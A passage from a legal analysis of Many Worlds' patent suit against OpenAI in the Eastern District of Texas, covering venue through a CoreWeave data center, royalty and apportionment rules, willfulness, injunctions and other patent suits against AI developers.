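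OpenAI has some control under the published agreement. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to change the technical specifications or to bring in a subcontractor for important work, and the two companies are to agree on a ticket system for repairs. But most of this resembles what any large customer would negotiate. The agreement states that "Neither Party is the agent of the other", though a judge would also look at how the companies actually work together.

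Even if the technicians are agents, they must also be conducting OpenAI's business. The agreement generally bars CoreWeave from OpenAI's data and makes OpenAI alone responsible for the software it runs. The technicians keep the machines working, while OpenAI's software answers users' questions. Their work seems similar to the maintenance in *In re Google*. Many Worlds would reply that running a campus of this size is more like operating a factory than maintaining equipment, because ChatGPT's answers are the product and these machines make them. CoreWeave (2025) supports this argument because it announced that its capacity would be used both to train OpenAI's models and to deliver them to users. OpenAI could answer that Denton is used only for training, if that is true.

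A contractor's presence has been enough to establish venue in this district before. Personalized Media Communications had also relied on Google's servers, according to a later order by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2020), and it needed a new theory after *In re Google*. It pointed to a company in Flower Mound, also in Denton County, that stored, repaired and shipped Google's devices. Gilstrap held that this company was Google's agent, and the Federal Circuit let the ruling stand. But shipping devices to customers is more clearly part of Google's business than looking after a rented computer is part of OpenAI's.

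#### A cloud provider serves OpenAI as a customer

This arrangement fits the public documents best, and it probably makes venue improper. In *Mobility Workx v. Amazon* (2025), the plaintiff relied partly on a server rack in another company's data center in Carrollton, Texas. The Eastern District held that a server at someone else's facility does not establish venue if none of the defendant's employees or agents regularly works there.

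OpenAI's position also looks better than Google's was in one respect, because CoreWeave owns the chips at Denton, whereas Google owned its servers and could stop the internet providers from moving them.

### Whether the alleged facts are enough

IPWatchdog concluded that the facts Many Worlds alleges, if true, should make East Texas a proper venue. The best reply is that the theory could fail even if all of them are true. The megawatts, processors, exclusive use and contract value describe the equipment and what OpenAI pays for it, but they don't show that anyone regularly works at Denton for OpenAI.

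Many Worlds could also make two bolder arguments. The Federal Circuit left open whether a machine could be an agent, so Many Worlds could say that OpenAI's software conducts its business at Denton without human help. The court noted, however, that this would mean a machine could be served with legal papers. One of the three judges, Evan Wallach, suggested that Google's users might be its agents because they supply the data it makes money from. ChatGPT users supply data too, but under that theory almost any online company would have a place of business in every district, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

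OpenAI has the stronger argument on the public evidence. Unpublished contracts and records of who enters the buildings could change this.

OpenAI must object to the venue in its first response to the complaint, or it loses the objection. Under the Federal Circuit's decision in *In re ZTE* (2018), Many Worlds would then have to prove that the venue is proper. Judges often allow an exchange of evidence on this point alone. In *Malikie Innovations Ltd., et al. v. Core Scientific, Inc* (2025), a Marshall judge approved seven requests for documents, seven written questions and ten hours of depositions over 60 days for a dispute about moving the case. OpenAI probably couldn't make the venue improper by leaving Denton now. Google removed its servers from the district during its case and conceded that this made no difference.

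If OpenAI wins a challenge to venue, the judge must dismiss the case or send it to a district where Many Worlds could have filed it, such as Northern California or Delaware. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a venue motion or ruling.

### Moving the case for convenience

Even if the venue is proper, OpenAI can ask the judge to move the case to a more convenient court. Many Worlds must show that the venue is proper, but OpenAI would have to show that the other court is clearly more convenient, and the transfer would be at the judge's discretion. The appeals court for Texas made such transfers harder to get in *In re Clarke* (2024), which requires clear proof that the gain in convenience would be significant and would actually happen.

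Core Scientific, which operates the Denton site, recently failed to meet this standard. Malikie, a patent company, had sued it in Marshall over bitcoin mining. Core Scientific runs facilities in the district, so it would have had trouble arguing that the venue was improper. It asked instead for a transfer to the Western District of Texas, where it now does most of its mining. In March, Weld (2026) reported in *Core Scientific Can't Move Crypto Patent Case Across Texas* that the judge had refused. The judge found that the Eastern District would be more convenient for several outside witnesses and that much of the alleged infringement had happened there.

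The Federal Circuit left that ruling in place in *In re Core Scientific, Inc.* (2026), partly because Core Scientific's request didn't address accusations Malikie had since added about the company's newer computing business in the district.

OpenAI would have better facts, because its headquarters is in San Francisco, where many of the engineers who know how File Search and Memory work are probably based, and neither inventor lives in the Eastern District. Many Worlds could name as witnesses technicians at Denton, who are unlikely to know how ChatGPT selects documents or words.

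### Why each side cares

The Eastern District lost much of its patent work after *TC Heartland*, but in 2024 it was again the country's busiest patent court, with about 1,000 new cases, roughly a quarter of the national total. Plaintiffs like its speed, its experienced judges and its juries, which have made large awards, including one to USAA that was later overturned on appeal. A quick trial date also pressures defendants to settle.

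OpenAI has good reason to prefer Northern California. MITII sued it over Sora in Southern California, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed to move the case north, according to a docket on GreyB. The judge there threw out MITII's patents four months later.

A suit in Delaware would avoid the venue dispute, because OpenAI OpCo resides there. According to Hetzscholdt, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies filed its November suits there, over patents by the same inventors.

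If renting a large share of a data center counts as having a place of business there, patent owners could sue many other AI companies in East Texas. The rush of suits against Google in 2018 suggests they would do so quickly.

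## What the plaintiff could win, and how similar suits have gone

If a jury finds that OpenAI infringed a valid claim, the Patent Act entitles Many Worlds to at least a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what OpenAI would have paid for a license. Many Worlds also wants an injunction and a larger award for willful infringement, but the law guarantees neither.

### What a reasonable royalty pays for

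Courts usually set the royalty by imagining a negotiation just before the infringement began. The jury has to assume both sides knew that the patent was valid and that OpenAI needed a license. For the '603 and '388 patents, the negotiation would be set in May 2025, when the patents issued, because OpenAI was already selling File Search and models with a temperature setting.

The royalty depends partly on what OpenAI could have done instead. If the '603 claim covers only cosine similarity and straight-line distance doesn't count as an equivalent, OpenAI could have switched to distance and returned the same results, so it would have had little reason to pay much. For the '388 patent, OpenAI can point out that it sells reasoning models that don't accept a temperature. The cost of an alternative is strong evidence of what a sensible buyer would have paid, though the Federal Circuit held in *Mars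 v. Coin Acceptors* (2008) that it isn't a strict ceiling on the royalty.

The royalty must also reflect only the value of the patented feature, a requirement called apportionment. It goes back to *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), in which an inventor had improved the part of a mop that holds the head. The Supreme Court refused to award damages based on the value of the whole mop. ChatGPT subscribers pay for many things besides vector search, including the language model, and Many Worlds can't collect for those.

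OpenAI would try to keep the jury from hearing its total revenue. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), a dispute over the software that checks whether a copy of Office or Windows is genuine, the jury awarded $388 million after hearing that the products had brought in about $19 billion. The Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages, partly because a figure that large makes almost any royalty look modest.

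### A hypothetical calculation

The numbers below are invented. They show how apportionment works and are not an estimate of what OpenAI might owe.

| Step | If the feature supplies 10% of the value | If it supplies 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% comes from products that use the feature | $200 million | $200 million |
| Share of that value due to the feature | $20 million | $100 million |
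| Royalty at 1% | $200,000 | $1 million |

Both columns use the same revenue and royalty rate. The fivefold difference comes entirely from a judgment about how much the feature matters to customers, so each side would hire an expert to argue about it. The results are also proportional to revenue. At $20 billion, they would be $4 million and $20 million.

The royalty rate has to match the revenue it is applied to. Suppose other companies had licensed a search patent for 1% of the revenue from a whole product. That 1% would already be low because search is only part of the product, so applying it to the reduced figure of $20 million would adjust for that twice. The opposite mistake is to apply a rate that companies pay on the feature alone to all $1 billion.

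Many Worlds also couldn't multiply the result by five just because it has five patents. The '742 and '603 accusations both cover searches of vector stores, and a company licensing both patents would not pay twice for the same benefit.

OpenAI charges developers separately for File Search, which makes apportionment easier. When OpenAI brought the tool to its newer interface in March 2025, it charged $2.50 per thousand searches, plus a storage fee. At that price, a billion searches would bring in $2.5 million, and a 1% royalty would be $25,000. Many Worlds would argue that this understates the tool's value, because the tool also attracts developers who then pay to use OpenAI's models. Memory and the search inside a ChatGPT project have no comparable price, because OpenAI doesn't sell them separately.

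### What an expert can tell the jury

The Federal Circuit made this kind of evidence harder to present in *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025). A Texas jury had awarded EcoFactor $20 million from Google over a smart thermostat patent. EcoFactor's damages expert relied on earlier licenses that three other companies had each bought for a lump sum. In each license, EcoFactor stated its belief that the sum reflected a certain royalty per thermostat, but the expert told the jury that the three companies had agreed to that rate.

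The court voted eight to two to order a new trial on damages. It held that the trial judge should have kept the jury from hearing testimony that the other companies had accepted the rate, because the licenses didn't show that they had. Two of the licenses stated that the payment was not a royalty based on sales. The two dissenting judges thought the majority had decided disputed facts that the jury should have decided.

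Experts can still derive a rate from a lump sum, but they need evidence of how both parties arrived at it. Many Worlds may have little such evidence, as IPWatchdog reported no licenses to the five patents. Uber Technologies and World Assets Consulting AG acquired other patents by the same inventors, and the prices could be a starting point if they come out in discovery. But those prices were for different inventions, and perhaps for several patents together.

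In *Rex Medical v. Intuitive Surgical* (2025), the plaintiff proved infringement of a valid patent but was awarded only $1. Rex had licensed a group of patents on surgical staplers to another company for $10 million, and a jury awarded it the same amount for infringement of just one. The trial judge cut the award because Rex had no evidence of how much of the license fee was for that patent, and the Federal Circuit upheld the cut.

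### How far back the damages reach

A patent owner can't collect for infringement more than six years before it sued. Ordinary damages also can't begin before the patent issues. For the five patents, those rules give these starting dates:

| Patent | Earliest date for ordinary damages | Which rule sets it |
|---|---|---|
| '742, '433 and '202 | August 31, 2020 | Six years before the suit |
| '603 | May 13, 2025 | Date of issue |
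| '388 | May 20, 2025 | Date of issue |

The six-year limit probably wouldn't reduce any damages Many Worlds wins, because ChatGPT didn't exist until November 2022 and OpenAI added the other accused features in 2024 and 2025. The patents' issue dates matter much more, because the '603 and '388 patents had been in force for less than 16 months when Many Worlds sued. But damages on all five patents would continue to grow until the patents expire or OpenAI stops infringing.

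As an exception, the owner can collect a royalty for the months between an application's publication and the patent's issue if the infringer actually knew of the published application and the claims stayed substantially the same. For the two newest patents, this would add at most seven months, starting in late October 2024. Many Worlds would need evidence that OpenAI knew of the applications at the time, and IPWatchdog reported none.

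Damages could also start much later than the table suggests. A company that sells a patented product is supposed to mark it with the patent's number or the address of a web page that lists the number. If it doesn't, it can't collect damages for infringement that happened before it notified the infringer. If ManyWorlds, Inc. owned the '742 patent while it sold unmarked software that used the invention, perhaps under its SYNXI name, damages on that patent might begin only with the complaint. In *Arctic Cat v. Bombardier* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the accused company only has to identify products it believes should have been marked. The patent owner must then prove that those products didn't use the invention. The marking rule doesn't apply when the owner asserts only method claims, so Many Worlds might avoid the problem that way.

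The transfer of the patents could also affect damages, because a buyer can collect for infringement that happened before the sale only if the transfer document expressly grants that right.

### Willful infringement

A judge can increase the damages to as much as three times the original amount if the infringement was willful. In the hypothetical calculation, that would raise $200,000 to at most $600,000.

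The Supreme Court made such awards easier to win in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). Before then, an infringer could usually escape them by raising a reasonable defense at trial, even if it hadn't thought of that defense when it copied the invention. The Court held that culpability depends on what the infringer knew or intended at the time. It also said that judges should reserve increased damages for egregious misconduct. A jury normally decides whether the infringement was willful, and the judge then decides whether to increase the award and by how much.

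To prove deliberate infringement, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knew of the patent, but that knowledge alone is not enough. In *Bayer v. Baxalta* (2021), the maker of a hemophilia drug knew of the patent and infringed it, but the Federal Circuit found too little evidence of deliberate infringement to send the question to the jury.

IPWatchdog reported no facts about when or how OpenAI learned of the patents, though the full complaint may contain some. MITII's suit over Sora had the same weakness. According to Ex Parte, MITII alleged that OpenAI knew of its patents but didn't say how or when OpenAI had learned of them.

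If Many Worlds has no evidence of willfulness from before the suit, it will probably rely on what OpenAI did after receiving the complaint. Marshall is a good court for that theory. In *BillJCo v. Cisco* (2021), Judge Gilstrap allowed a plaintiff to pursue willfulness based on knowledge that came from the complaint. But the theory would cover only infringement from late 2026 onward. Also, a company that keeps selling its product while defending itself with serious arguments is not an obvious example of egregious misconduct.

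In an exceptional case, a judge can also order the loser, whether plaintiff or defendant, to pay the winner's legal fees. After Gilstrap rejected eDekka's patent in 2015, he ordered the company to pay about $390,000 in fees.

### Whether a judge would order OpenAI to stop

An injunction could be worth far more than the royalties, because OpenAI might pay a great deal to avoid removing search or memory from ChatGPT. The Federal Circuit used to grant one almost automatically to a patent owner that won. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a dispute over online sales, and required the owner to show four things:

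- it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired
- money would not be enough to compensate for that injury
- an injunction is fair, considering the hardship to each side
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

A company that sells no product has trouble with the first two. If a bicycle-lamp maker loses customers to a copy, it may never win them back, and nobody can say exactly what they would have bought later. A company that only licenses its patents loses license fees, which a court can award afterward. Many Worlds' request for continuing royalties suggests that money would satisfy it. If it does sell a competing product, its case for an injunction would be much stronger.

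The other two factors also seem to favor OpenAI. Shutting down vector stores would disrupt the businesses that have built software on them, while Many Worlds would lose little by waiting for payment. In a separate opinion in *eBay*, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that when a patent covers only a small part of a product, the owner can use the threat of an injunction to demand more than the patent is worth.

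The Court said that some owners who license their patents could still get injunctions, such as university researchers and independent inventors, who might reasonably prefer licensing to making products. But *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), by the law professor Christopher Seaman, found that trial judges granted only about one-sixth of requests from companies whose business was enforcing patents, compared with about four-fifths of requests from companies with products. MercExchange didn't get an injunction when its case returned to the trial judge, and eBay later bought the patents.

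When a judge refuses an injunction, the infringer usually pays a continuing royalty instead. The judge can set a higher rate than the jury used for past infringement, because the infringer now knows it is infringing.

#### The push to relax the test

The US government began arguing in 2025 for a more generous reading of *eBay*. That June, the Justice Department and the USPTO filed a joint statement in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, another suit in Marshall, arguing that an owner with no product can also suffer an injury that money won't repair, because a patent's value is often very hard to calculate. *EcoFactor* gives that argument some unexpected support, since stricter rules on royalty evidence make the calculation harder. However, damages can be hard to prove even when money would repair the injury, and a judge could reply that Many Worlds should bring better evidence.

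Congress has considered a larger change, the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, which Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton reintroduced in February 2025. It would make judges presume that a winning patent owner should get an injunction unless the infringer shows why not. Supporters say that large companies now find it cheaper to infringe and pay later, since the worst likely outcome is the royalty they would have owed anyway. Opponents make Kennedy's point about leverage, which applies strongly to a product such as ChatGPT that may use thousands of inventions. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

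Under current law, Many Worlds is unlikely to get an injunction unless it turns out to have a competing product. But the possibility of one can still raise the price of a settlement, and Many Worlds can cite the government's position in its favor.

### Other patent suits against AI developers

#### MITII and the meaning of a dismissal

OpenAI won the suit over Sora, but the judgment doesn't show that it won on the merits of the patents. PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* reproduces the May 8, 2026 order, which dismissed the case "with prejudice", so MITII can't bring it again. Plaintiffs who accept a payment usually agree to the same kind of dismissal. If OpenAI did pay MITII, the case would be evidence that such suits can be profitable.

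According to Bloomberg Law, the judge dismissed MITII's case because the patents were ineligible, so MITII lost rather than settled. The ruling also affects other companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Blonder-Tongue v. University of Illinois* (1971) that an owner who has had a fair chance to defend a patent and lost generally can't enforce it against someone else. Unless an appeals court reverses the ruling, MITII probably can't enforce the claims it covers against anyone. PatSnap therefore appears to be mistaken in stating that the grounds were not public and that the patents can still be used against other companies.

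The case also lasted 211 days, not the 119 that PatSnap reports. PatSnap counts from January 9, 2026, when the suit arrived in Northern California, but MITII first sued in Southern California on October 9, 2025, according to the docket on GreyB. MITII agreed to give OpenAI more time to respond, which took up most of the first three months, and Many Worlds could do the same in Marshall.

The judge did not need to decide whether Sora infringed, and MITII might have lost on that question too. Its patent claims required the user to select a "well-known animation character", but Ex Parte noted that the only picture in the complaint came from a video of a real person dancing.

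#### Yonce

On the same day that MITII first sued, Haden Christian Yonce filed a patent suit in Delaware without a lawyer. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as defendants. Yonce also asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue before either side has presented its full case. The listing identifies no patents and has no entries after the first day, so it is unclear what the suit was about or how it ended.

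#### Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies

The suits most closely related to Many Worlds' are the two that Hetzscholdt described, which Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies LLC reportedly filed against Anthropic and OpenAI in Delaware on November 12, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms that a Texas company sued Anthropic that day over patents on attention in AI models. Hetzscholdt's post is the only source for the suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, produced the post's assessment that the evidence of infringement looks thin, so that assessment deserves no weight.

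According to the post, both suits concern the same five patents, which issued in 2025 and contain 1,080 claims in total. The plaintiff asserts only a small selection of those claims for now. The accusations reportedly cover how the companies build and train their models, along with reasoning, memory, retrieval, coding agents and image handling. They also include turning queries into vectors and searching stored content, which Many Worlds accuses OpenAI of doing in Marshall.

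The only documented tie between the two plaintiffs is that Flinn and Moneypenny are the inventors in both sets of cases. Ownership records suggest some separation. ManyWorlds, Inc. owned the '603 and '388 patents, but a USPTO notice lists Flinn personally as the owner of an attention patent by Flinn and Moneypenny that issued in August 2025. That patent traces back to January 2016, one of the dates in Hetzscholdt's post, so it could be among the five in Delaware, but this is not confirmed.

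If OpenAI does face both suits, it can argue in each that part of the value of its search and memory features comes from the other set of patents. It would also have a reason to refuse any settlement that didn't include a license to everything the two inventors have patented. Getting that license would be simple if the same people control both plaintiffs, but difficult otherwise.

#### Universities and licensing companies

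Research institutions have also begun to sue. Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) described a suit in Delaware over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. The reporter, Blake Brittain, later corrected the headline's claim about the plaintiff, which is a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions and is not part of the university. Reuters also called the suit the first patent case thought to target Anthropic, but Yonce had named the company nine months earlier.

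The nonprofit wants damages and an injunction. It resembles the university researchers that the Supreme Court mentioned in *eBay*, as does MIT, which according to Robert has sued Amazon once and Microsoft twice since May. Their cases could therefore test the injunction rule on facts more favorable to a patent owner than Many Worlds seems to have.

On the day the nonprofit sued, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used. That sum is a poor guide to a patent case. Copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringed, even if the owner can't prove any loss, and the settlement covered hundreds of thousands of books. Patent law has no such awards, so Many Worlds would have to prove the value of what OpenAI used.

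Patent owners sue smaller AI companies too. Weld (2026), in *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware*, reported that one patent owner had sued five makers of transcription, speech-to-text and customer-service software. An owner that sues several small companies at once often wants quick settlements, though nothing reported about these five suits shows that this owner did.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

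MITII's suit, which it lost, is the only one of these with a known result. One result is too few to show that patent owners generally lose against AI developers. Even if they won nine such cases out of ten, the first to finish would have a one in ten chance of being a loss.

The first cases to finish are also not typical. A judge can dismiss a suit over a weak patent within months, while a suit over a strong one may take years to reach a verdict, so the early results of any new kind of litigation tend to understate how well plaintiffs do. Settlements are hard to classify as wins or losses because their terms are usually secret. Singular Computing, a small company with patents on computer processors, sought $1.67 billion from Google over the chips Google uses for AI. The two sides settled in January 2024, as the trial was about to end, and didn't disclose the amount.

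The patents in these suits differ too much for an average to be meaningful. MITII's described sending animated messages, the Tennessee nonprofit's concern neuroscience-inspired computing, and MIT's newest suit is about a chip. Of the possible Delaware rulings, one on Flinn and Moneypenny's attention patents would be most relevant to Many Worlds, but those patents have different claims and a later priority date.
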